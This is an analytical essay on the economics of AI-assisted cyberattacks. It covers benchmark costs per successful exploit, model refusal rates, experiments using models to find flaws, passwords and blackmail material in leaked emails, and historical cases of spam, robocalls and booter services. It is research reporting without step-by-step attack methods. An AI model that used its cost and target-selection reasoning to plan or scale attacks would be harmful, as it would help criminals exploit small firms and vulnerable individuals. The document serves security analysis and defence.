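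Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges covering the skills needed at the bottlenecks. Limited to 30 commands per challenge, the model solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It did best at operational security (40%), which includes avoiding detection, and worst at exploiting software flaws (6.25%). The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly made attackers faster and let them operate on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. The score is now out of date, but the study has a more lasting limitation. The team set out to measure falling costs but reported the share of challenges solved, and used it to suggest where costs might fall. They did not publish what any success had cost.

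### What successes have cost in tests

Newer studies report costs in dollars. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models in July 2026 on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. Each model attempted every challenge three times, for 117 runs per model. In most cases, a run ended and counted as a failure once it had cost $2.10.

The published cost per solve appears to divide the spending on all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58, for instance, exceeds the maximum possible cost of 39 runs under the cap. Dividing the same totals by the number of successful runs in all three rounds gives figures a third as large, which match the definition of expected cost per success used here.

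| Model | Success rate | Refusals in 117 runs | Published cost per solve | Expected cost per success, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table, at 14 cents, only because it refused in 106 of its 117 runs and a refusal costs almost nothing. It succeeded in the other 11. An attacker could not count on buying more successes at that price, because the model might refuse the same task every time. Cost per success and success rate should therefore be reported together.

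The spending limit also affected the cost per success. Kassianik and colleagues reanalyzed DeepSeek v4 Flash's runs, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. The success rate fell from 86.4% to 76.1%, but the recalculated cost per success also fell, from $0.48 to $0.34, because the additional successes under the higher limit had cost about $1.50 each. An attacker with many targets might therefore do better with the lower limit, even though a tester measuring peak ability would choose the higher one.

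The researchers also tested defence, using 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for $28.80. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. In these tests, extra spending helped attackers more than defenders, but the comparison is weak because some models may have learned the answers to the defensive questions in training. The questions are old and public, and Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any of the evidence.

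Smart contracts allow a more direct comparison of costs and gains. They are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so a successful attack has a measurable value. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that researchers can copy real contracts into an isolated environment, where the same sequence of transactions always gives the same result.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, ran six models twice on each of 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54.2% of runs at an average cost of $3.59 per run, or $6.62 per success. o3 succeeded in 43.1% at $0.35 per run, or $0.81 per success. Successful runs generally used more computation than failed ones, unlike in Irregular's examples.

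All 36 contracts were known to be vulnerable, but an attacker would usually have to search for a vulnerable one. If only one contract in a thousand had a flaw of this kind, o3-pro's cost per success would rise from $6.62 to about $6,600. Gervais and Zhou also allow $3 per contract for infrastructure when they calculate profits. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fees averaged about $0.03 a run, so making that model free would reduce the attacker's combined bill for infrastructure and AI by only about 1%.

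To measure the cost of the search, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 in October 2025 on simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, once per contract. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each, and found two contracts that an attacker could steal from. A test report might well round that 0.07% success rate to zero. The expected cost per success was $1,738 and the average gain was $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per exploit. A few hours of paid engineering work would have turned that into a loss, but the gains can cover the model's fees even at a tiny success rate.

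Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall sharply. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. They infer that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successes for the same money. That would follow only if failed runs also became shorter, and most of the money in their search went on runs that found nothing. The researchers note that attackers could also save money by ruling out unpromising contracts before running the model.

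More expensive models do not always succeed more often. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% for exploitation at $0.37 a case. Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. A developer that tests only its most capable model could miss the one that an attacker on a budget would choose.

Peak ability and cost are separate measures, but a more capable model can cost less per successful attack if it fails much less often. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two models turned since-fixed flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the experiment. If both models had made the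 same number of attempts at the same price per attempt, the cost per exploit would have fallen about ninetyfold. If Mythos Preview had cost five times as much per attempt, it would still have fallen about eighteenfold.

Some developers have begun to include costs in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Irregular names two exceptions to the usual practice of reporting only success. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card gives the success rate on one hacking test, along with the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial. An update to the GPT-5.2 card gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. For the Claude test, dividing the average cost of a trial by the success rate gives the expected cost per success. The average cost of a successful trial understates this figure because it leaves out the cost of failed trials.

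Nearly all these figures are model fees. Kassianik and colleagues leave out servers, storage and the time of the people who review the results, and none of the smart-contract figures includes the cost of laundering the proceeds. These omissions matter less when attacks run without supervision and pay out in cryptocurrency. For fraud against individuals, where someone may have to manage bank accounts and move the money, model fees could be a small part of the total cost.

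### When the figure misleads

Dividing cost by success rate assumes that an attacker can keep trying. This is reasonable for someone who attacks thousands of systems and doesn't mind which ones they break into, but not when one failure alerts the defender, who may then fix the flaw or call the police. With a 4.16% chance of success per attempt and only three attempts before the defender reacts, the attacker has a 12% chance of getting in, however much money they have left. Irregular accepts that for high-stakes attacks on a specific target, the chance of succeeding within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

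The cost per success also rises when only careful attacks are counted. *StealthBench* (2026) reports the cost per success, then the cost per success that a panel of AI judges also considered safe, taking into account how discreetly the model had worked. Between the two measures, the cost rose from $0.31 to $0.54 for GLM 5.2 and by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The real cost per success may be much higher than tests without live defences suggest, because security staff and monitoring software can block attempts that would have worked in the laboratory. It could also be lower, because criminals may have better tools than the testers or find cheaper ways to use the model. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for this instead of trying to copy the attacker's methods exactly.

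Price changes can make a result out of date even if the model and the task stay the same. A success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly, or publishing token counts along with dollar costs so that readers can apply current prices.

Finally, an attacker may be unable to reproduce the test. Professional testers have software that lets a model run commands, recover from errors and work for long periods. A novice without it would pay more for each success or never succeed. A skilled group might spend heavily on its own tools at first and then pay less per attack than the testers did.

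Access to the model can make just as much difference. After OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Cybench rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. The researchers warn that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, so verification may not explain the whole increase. But a criminal whose requests were still refused might pay more per successful attack than tests with a verified account indicate.

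## Targets that become worth attacking when costs fall

A criminal who knows what a successful attack costs can work out which victims are worth the trouble. Attacking a target makes money on average if

success rate × loss × share the attacker keeps > cost of an attempt

Attackers rarely keep everything the victim loses, because stolen goods sell at a discount and helpers such as money launderers take a cut. As an invented example, suppose that a fraud succeeds against 1% of targets, costs each victim $1,500 and leaves the fraudster with half of that. Each approach brings in $7.50 on average (1% × $1,500 × 50%). The fraudster loses money if an approach costs $40 in labour, but makes an average profit of $7 if software can do the same work for $0.50.

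The break-even value is the smallest gain from a target that covers the attacker's costs. It equals the expected cost per success, which falls from $4,000 to $50 in the example. Because the fraudster keeps only half of what a victim loses, the smallest loss that makes a victim worth attacking falls from $8,000 to $100. The fraud is no more convincing than before, but it now pays to try it on people with very little money.

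The number of new targets depends on how many people or firms fall between the old and new break-even values. Suppose that no target is worth more than $1 million, and that halving the value always doubles the number of targets worth at least that much. The eightyfold fall in the example would then make about 80 times as many targets worth attacking, but would only roughly double the total money at risk. Under this assumption, cheaper attacks would have a much larger effect on who suffers than on the total criminals could take.

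### Why most people used to escape

Long before criminals had language models, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) used the same reasoning to explain why most internet users seemed to get through each year unharmed despite widespread insecure habits. It argued that an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that work on somebody are not. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

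In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, sorts attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people targeted. He calls an attack scalable if targeting twice as many people costs hardly any more, as with spam. Attacks that involve researching each victim, or talking each one into a payment, cost about twice as much for twice as many people. Herley thought that most types of attack were of this second kind. With two billion people online, even two million criminals would have had a thousand potential victims each, far too many to work through one by one.

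A language model can do some of the work on each victim. Even a fully automated scam is not scalable in Herley's strict sense, because every extra conversation uses more tokens. But high costs per victim were what protected people, and a few cents in model fees protects them much less than an hour of a swindler's time.

### Wasted effort and the Nigerian prince

Attackers also spend effort on people who never pay. If 1% of people would fall for a scam, approaching everyone makes money only if the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer has to pick out likely victims. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why scam emails tell such absurd stories. The first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A far-fetched tale about a Nigerian fortune puts off sceptical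 people, who would take up the scammer's time and then back out, so the people who reply are the most gullible. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned another West African country.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails and earn almost nothing from them. This is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation, but the underlying arithmetic applies to any attack that takes effort after the first contact.

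Herley's model can also show the effect of cheaper conversations. Suppose that 1% of people are susceptible and that each successful scam brings in $1,000. Given one susceptible person and one who is not, the scammer can tell which is which 90% of the time. At $100 a conversation, this matches one of Herley's own examples. The second column uses the same formula with a cost of $10.

| Per 100,000 people, at the most profitable strategy | $100 a conversation | $10 a conversation |
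|---|---|---|
| Share of susceptible people approached | 34% | 82% |
| Conversations | about 1,600 | about 18,800 |
| Victims | 340 | 818 |
| Success rate | 21% | 4% |

The number of victims more than doubles, while the number of conversations grows more than elevenfold. It is now worth the scammer's while to try people who probably won't pay, so the success rate falls even as the harm rises. Counting attempts would therefore greatly overestimate the change, and looking only at the success rate would make it seem like an improvement. The exact numbers depend on Herley's assumption about how susceptibility varies between people, which nobody has measured for AI-run scams.

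Cheaper attempts also make small operators less likely to run out of money before they succeed. Herley describes an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 an attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Even if the attack is profitable in the long run, this attacker has a 60% chance of spending the whole budget without a success. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget would buy 50,000 attempts, and failing every time would be practically impossible.

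Herley found that variety protects people as well. In the $100 example, the scammer approaches 34% of the susceptible people. If the susceptible were split into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, that share would drop to about 2%, because each group would have too few victims to justify the wasted attempts. Users of obscure software have been protected in a similar way.

### Rare software and tailored extortion

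Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could take this protection away. They describe a profit-seeking attacker with a simple equation:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding and building the exploit

Finding a flaw in a program with 10 million users is harder than finding one in a program with 10,000, but not a thousand times harder, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. They have also used the same method on every victim, because studying each one to find something they would pay more for took too much labour. Ransomware, for example, locks people's files and demands payment, which works on most victims because almost everyone wants their files back. Carlini and colleagues think language models could both lower the cost of finding flaws and raise the profit from each victim.

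To test the first idea, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand, three of high severity and 16 of medium. The model fees came to $270, or about $14 for each confirmed flaw and $90 for each high-severity one.

If an extension had 900 users, an attacker would need to make only 10 cents from each to recover the $90 it cost to find a serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues still judged the attack unprofitable, noting that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for a common type of web flaw. Labour was probably a bigger obstacle than model fees. The model could not produce and test working exploits, so people had to check all 54 reports. If each check cost $50, the cost per serious flaw would rise from $90 to $990. A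 model that could check its own reports would eliminate most of that increase.

The researchers then looked at what an attacker could do with a victim's files after breaking in, using about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost about $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra spending would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents, not counting the cost of having people remove false alarms.

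They also tested whether a model could find material for blackmail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's emails and correctly identified one person who was having an affair with a colleague. None of the other models they tried could do this reliably, and running Claude on everyone's emails would cost several thousand dollars. If it cost $3,000, or $20 per employee, the attacker would have to recover the full amount from one victim. The experiment did not test whether a victim would pay, and it assumed that the attacker had already broken in.

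A search of one million public images produced an even worse return. It found 12 images with genuinely sensitive financial information. At about one cent an image, the search would cost $10,000, or about $833 per sensitive image.

Two other experiments deal more directly with variety. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English, while the language model's results varied by only about 6% between languages. Hundreds of millions of people speak these languages, so they were protected because the tools worked poorly, not because there were too few potential victims. In the other experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adapted one attack to five web applications written in four programming languages, with only a minor failure on one of them. Previously, an attacker would have needed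 a programmer to rework the attack for each application.

Carlini and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that their attacks were too expensive to use widely in 2025, so their argument depends on falling prices. GPT-4o mini found the Enron passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. The experiments therefore give good evidence that models can do the work of attacking small or unusual targets, which attackers used to skip, but weaker evidence about when that work will become profitable.

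### Have attackers moved to smaller targets?

Xiao and colleagues' search for vulnerable smart contracts comes closest to measuring whether small targets would be profitable, but it was a simulation, so it cannot show whether criminals have begun to attack them.

In *Who Pays?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow predicts that small firms and firms outside the United States may suffer the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks because they may be less able to defend themselves. Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, and later about 200, mostly large multinationals. Smaller firms may be unable to afford such a model or the staff to use it. This is a plausible reason to expect losses to shift towards smaller firms, but Surnow does not count victims by size, and the article's examples of losses come from large companies such as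 the casino operator Caesars, which paid $15 million in 2023.

In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda expected to find that the market had moved towards obscure software in the year after Carlini and colleagues' paper, but one buyer of exploits was still offering up to $7 million for a complete attack on iPhones. High prices for attacks on popular products do not rule out growth in attacks on obscure ones, but they suggest a reason to doubt that attackers will switch. Any target above the break-even value is profitable, but an attacker with limited time will still choose the most profitable ones first. If AI also makes large targets cheaper to attack, criminals may have little reason to attack small ones until they can attack both at once.

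Claims from security companies need particular care because a company that sells more of its products to small businesses will detect more attacks on them, even if attackers have not changed their behaviour. A convincing study would follow a fixed group of organisations over several years and compare the rates of successful attacks on small and large ones. It would also have to separate tailored attacks from spam and generic malware, which reached ordinary people long before AI. Researchers would need similar rates for individuals and for speakers of different languages, adjusted for the many victims who never report a crime.

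### Getting the money out

Cheap break-ins may not lead to many more thefts if the attacker cannot collect the money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves depend on money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that banks cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail, so the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Stolen access sells for little because the money is hard to collect. Herley cites a market that paid about $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each.

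Spending $20 to study each victim's emails, as in the blackmail experiment, makes sense only if it raises the expected gain per victim from cents to more than $20. Tailored extortion might do that, since a frightened victim might pay far more than a password is worth, but Carlini and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

Cashing out also puts a floor under the break-even value. In the opening example, suppose that the fraudster has to pay $600 per success to get the money out, in addition to losing half of it. The smallest profitable loss is then

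(cost of an attempt ÷ success rate + $600) ÷ 50%

With $40 of labour per approach, a victim must have at least $9,200 to lose to be worth attacking. With a $0.50 approach, the threshold is $1,300. The cost of an approach has fallen eightyfold, but the threshold has fallen only sevenfold. Even if approaches were free, a victim with less than $1,200 to lose would not be worth attacking. Payment companies can raise this floor, as they have done against spammers.

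### Attackers who reuse what works

Criminals may also ignore new opportunities because their old methods still earn enough. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) proposes that attackers who target large numbers of computers delay developing new exploits for as long as they can. A new exploit has a high upfront cost, while an old one still works on every computer whose owner has not installed the fix. In the model, attackers switch only when the expected revenue from additional computers justifies the cost.

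The researchers tested this on about two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on its customers' computers. The records predate language models. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, the researchers checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. Repeats were the most common pattern in every category of software. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same flaw. Earlier research they cite found that attackers were using only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases.

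This weakens the claim that cheaper exploits will lead to attacks on everything vulnerable. If an old exploit already reaches most users of a program, a second one for the same version adds little revenue, however cheap it is. But the model is much less reassuring about obscure software, where a new exploit reaches people the old one could not.

In one exception to the usual pattern in the data, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. The code for exploiting the second was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the first, so it took almost no extra work to write. One pair of flaws is thin evidence, but it fits the theory that attackers were avoiding the work of developing new exploits rather than showing a preference for old methods. If AI makes most new exploits nearly as easy to develop as that one, the theory predicts that attackers will use more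 of them.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is not the only possible explanation, since a shortage of skilled exploit developers or difficulty in buying the parts of an attack could produce a similar pattern. AI could quickly relieve a shortage of skill, but would do less about unreliable suppliers. The study's regressions also explain only around a tenth of the variation in how many computers each attack reached.

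### Cheaper defence for the same targets

Defenders can use the same models. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, checking one browser extension cost about $1.35, and a developer needs to check only their own. An attacker has to pay for the whole search, which cost $90 per serious flaw found. On model fees alone, the developer of an obscure program has a large advantage.

Cheaper security checks help only if developers act on the results, though. Carlini and colleagues reported the confirmed flaws to the extensions' developers, and only one replied and fixed the problem. The others apparently did not use the results, even though they were free. A program with a few hundred users may have no maintainer, and cheaper checks will then help only if someone else, such as the store that distributes it, pays for them and removes unsafe programs. Surnow suggests a similar arrangement for small firms,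 in which an AI company or a trusted third party would scan their networks.

As another defence, Herley proposed wasting attackers' time with decoys that look like promising victims. In one of his examples, reducing the share of genuine victims from 1% to 0.1% cut the number of people successfully attacked by a factor of 45. Automated decoys would be cheap to run, but they work best when each false lead costs the attacker money. Scammers who have a model write to a decoy lose only the model's fees, rather than the week's income they would lose by spending a week writing to it themselves.

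## Spam, robocalls and crime sold as a service: what happened when attacks became cheap before

Three earlier sharp drops in the cost of attacks give some idea of what cheaper AI-assisted attacks might do. Email and then internet telephony made it almost free to contact strangers, and online markets let people without technical skill buy attacks from people who had it. Attempts multiplied each time, but losses did not track the number of attempts.

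### Spam

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals controlled remotely, to measure how often spam led to a sale. The researchers ran eight of the relays that carried the operators' instructions to these computers. Through these relays, they changed the links in outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website, which showed an error message instead of taking payment. The recipients would have received the spam anyway. Over 26 days, the researchers followed a campaign for an online pharmacy.

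| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million emails, so sending this many would have cost nearly $28,000, or about $1,000 per sale. The advertiser would probably have kept only half of each $98 order as commission, and would have lost money unless the price of sending fell to a twentieth of that rate. Kanich and colleagues suspected the people advertising the pharmacy ran the botnet themselves and so didn't pay this fee. They estimated the whole botnet could bring in about $3.5 million a year in pharmacy sales, far less than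 the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that one security expert had claimed for Storm.

For advertising by post, Kanich and colleagues cite a cost of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters and a response rate of 2.15%, which works out at $12 to $47 per response. Spam was at least 3,000 times cheaper to send, but so few people responded that each sale cost at least 20 times as much as a response to a letter.

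Filters account for much of the difference. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' test accounts at Gmail and Yahoo reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. But spammers responded to filters by sending more, so spam grew partly because each message had become less likely to work.

The success rate also depended on what the email asked for. Storm's operators ran two other campaigns inviting people to open a fake electronic postcard, and about one email in 230,000 led someone to run the file, more than 50 times the rate of pharmacy purchases. The researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales through one botnet are too few to describe spam in general.

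Spam cost its recipients far more than it earned its senders. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, even without counting costs outside the United States. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the estimate combines the cost to users of spam that gets past filters with the cost of anti-spam technology. The value of the few seconds each user loses is guesswork, but even if the total were ten times too high, the cost would still be ten times the revenue.

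Multiplying attempts by the success rate and the loss per success would miss nearly all of this harm, because it came from emails that failed. For attacks this numerous, the calculation needs another term:

yearly harm = attempts × (success rate × loss per success + cost of handling each attempt)

The handling cost includes filtering, deleting and investigating. It is tiny for one email, but people and firms pay it on every attempt.

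### The banks behind the spam

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, looked for the step in the spam business that would be hardest to replace. The researchers followed links from spam to the shops and placed orders to see who processed the payments and shipped the goods. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and thousands of companies could host a website. But three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and opening an account with a new bank took days or weeks. Over the next four months, the sellers mostly stayed with the banks already identified, and only one new bank appeared.

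Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing those banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from heavy blows before. Trademark owners tried a similar approach against counterfeiters. They bought counterfeit goods, identified the bank that took the payment and complained to the card networks. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, found that this did real damage to the sellers. The sellers adapted, and McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (2016) describes intermediaries who specialised in keeping card payments open for counterfeit shops. But payment is still a weak point for fraudulent shops. *ScamMagnifier* (2025) calls the checkout their most critical component and notes that payment companies' checks on merchants hinder fraudsters.

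Spam made up 80–90% of email for several years before its share began to fall in 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). The security company Kaspersky put the share at about 47% in 2024. Better filters, botnet takedowns and pressure on banks all came at around the same time, and some spammers probably moved to social media, so it is hard to say which measure reduced spam the most.

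### Robocalls

A robocall is an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded message. In the 1980s, a long-distance call in the United States cost tens of cents a minute, and a telemarketer making many calls at once had to lease many phone lines. Internet telephony carries calls as data, so one computer anywhere in the world can place thousands of calls at a time, for a cent or less a minute each. Callers can also spoof their number, so that a false one appears on the recipient's screen.

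YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of American robocalls.

| Year | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalls (billions) | 29 | 48 | 58.5 | 46 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 55 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

Enterprise Security Tech (2026) explains that YouMail extrapolates these totals from calls to its own users, who may not be typical. The totals also include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders.

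Congress responded to the surge with the TRACED Act, which became law at the end of 2019. It raised penalties, gave regulators more time to bring cases and required phone companies to authenticate caller ID. Under the authentication system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call originates attaches a digital signature stating how confident it is that the caller may use the number, and the company receiving the call checks the signature. Large carriers had to adopt the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by mid-2021, and many smaller ones had longer.

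Total robocall volume did not fall afterwards, and has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Older networks cannot carry the signatures, and a signature shows only who may use a number, so a scammer who rents a real number can get a valid signature. But complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Authentication may have helped to block or label the worst calls without reducing the total, or people may have stopped answering and complaining; these figures do not show which.

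Cutting off a particular operation had a clearer effect. In July 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered American phone companies to stop carrying calls from a car-warranty sales group that had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. The FCC later reported that warranty calls had fallen by 99%. But the national total of robocalls rose the next year because other callers made more of them.

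Losses did not follow call volume either, so a count of calls would have been a poor guide to the money lost. According to the FTC, people reported losing about $690 million in 2021 to fraud that began with a phone call, and about $950 million in 2024. Reported losses therefore rose by more than a third, while YouMail's count of robocalls rose by only about 5%. The two series do not cover quite the same thing, because some phone scams start with a live caller and many victims never report their losses.

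In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that told them not to vote. In February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers who use them need the recipient's consent, as they do for other robocalls. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for spoofing the caller ID. The phone company that first carried the calls paid $1 million to settle its part of the case. It had given them the highest level of authentication, although the caller had no right to use the number displayed.

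This call did not depend on AI for its scale. Robocallers could already play one recording to any number of people, and a human impersonator could have made the recording. Cloning made the impersonation easier and perhaps more convincing. (Synthetic voices raise a different problem in hoax emergency calls, where a single believable call can do the damage.)

Robocalls have not visibly surged after three years of cheap voice cloning. ConsumerAffairs' *Robocalls fell sharply in January, but billions still reached U.S. consumers* (2026) put the January total at just under 3.9 billion, down 18% on a year earlier. ConsumerAffairs reported that the total had risen to 4.35 billion by July 2026, the highest in a year and about the same as in July 2025. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the July calls.

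### Crime sold as a service

Spammers divided their work among specialists. Savage (2013) describes affiliate programmes in which the organisers handled payment, customer service and delivery, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission of 25–60%. Almost anyone could join, but the top 10% of affiliates generated about 80% of the revenue. Easy entry had added many people who sold very little, so the number of spammers was a poor guide to total sales.

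Exploit kits applied the same division of labour to infecting computers. A kit's developers packaged attacks on flaws in browsers and their plug-ins, and customers could pay to use it without knowing anything about those flaws. The customer supplied the malware to install and the visitors to infect. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier et al., 2012) examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and found 32 prominent families of malware spreading in this way. A handful of kits delivered most of this malware, and the most popular kit accounted for 29% of the addresses.

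That concentration made the business fragile. When Russian police arrested the developer of the leading kit in 2013, the kit quickly faded, although competitors took over many of its customers. Browser makers did more lasting damage by installing updates automatically and dropping the plug-ins that the kits relied on, because every seller needed flaws that could still be exploited.

Attack-for-hire sites, often called booters, sell denial-of-service attacks to people who could not carry them out themselves. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, put the typical price at a few tens of dollars a month. To measure the effect of police action, they combined five years of attack measurements with the sites' own usage counts:

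- Taking down a single site reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.
- After a large online forum closed its market for these services, attacks fell for 13 weeks.
- An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

British police also bought search advertisements warning potential customers that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept increasing. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that some customers were casual enough to be deterred by a warning.

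A later study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025), gives less reason for optimism about takedowns. It examined two waves of seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites in the first wave returned, typically within a day, although their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. The second wave made little difference. Replacing a website was cheap and customers could soon find another, so the police had to keep intervening to hold attacks down.

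Ransomware is the most lucrative version of this arrangement. Developers supply the software and often the website for negotiating with victims. Affiliates break into organisations, sometimes with access bought from another specialist, and commonly keep 70–80% of the ransom. They do not have to write ransomware, but they still need some skill to get into a large company and work through its network. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) traced about 13,500 ransom payments worth more than $101 million. It found that affiliate groups collected more per payment than sellers of simple mass-market ransomware and laundered the money more efficiently. Choke points in the payments were easy to identify for mass-market ransomware but harder to identify for affiliate groups.

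Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, which it attributes to police action and victims' growing refusal to pay. Yet ransomware groups listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. Some of these listings may be exaggerated, since the groups want to look successful, and the payment figures leave out the cost of recovering from an attack.

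### Why the outcomes differed

The bottleneck explains these outcomes better than the price of an attempt does. Spammers could send billions of emails, but filters removed most of them and few banks would take the payments. Cryptocurrency let ransomware groups bypass the banks, which helps explain how they could demand millions of dollars from a single victim. Booter customers only wanted to knock someone offline, so they had no stolen money to collect, and the sites could stay in business on small subscriptions.

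The most effective defences made attacks harder or more expensive in ways attackers could not easily avoid. A spammer could replace a blocked domain name for a dollar, but needed weeks to replace a bank. Exploit kit developers could survive the loss of a competitor more easily than they could survive automatic browser updates. Caller-ID authentication was less effective because callers could rent real numbers and find phone companies willing to vouch for them.

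Even so, cheap attacks can do harm. Spam cost society far more than it earned spammers, and filters kept it under control only because firms went on paying for them. Without that spending, Rao and Reiley argue, the cost would have been much higher. In the early years of spam, a forecast based only on the price of sending it would have overestimated spammers' income. Using that income to estimate the harm would have given a figure that was far too low.

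### Where AI breaks the analogy

Emails and phone calls became cheap, but attackers still had to deal with each person who responded, and on Herley's account that labour protected most people. In a typical phone scam, a recording invites the listener to press a key, and then a paid agent takes over. Language models and synthetic voices can do some of the agent's work, which lowers the amount a victim must be worth for the scam to break even. They can also tailor the first message to each recipient.

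If scammers replace their agents with AI, losses could therefore rise while the number of calls stays the same. The FTC and YouMail figures for 2021 to 2024 show this pattern, but losses began rising before capable voice models were widely available, and nothing in the figures links the rise to AI. The figures still show that counting calls could miss such a change.

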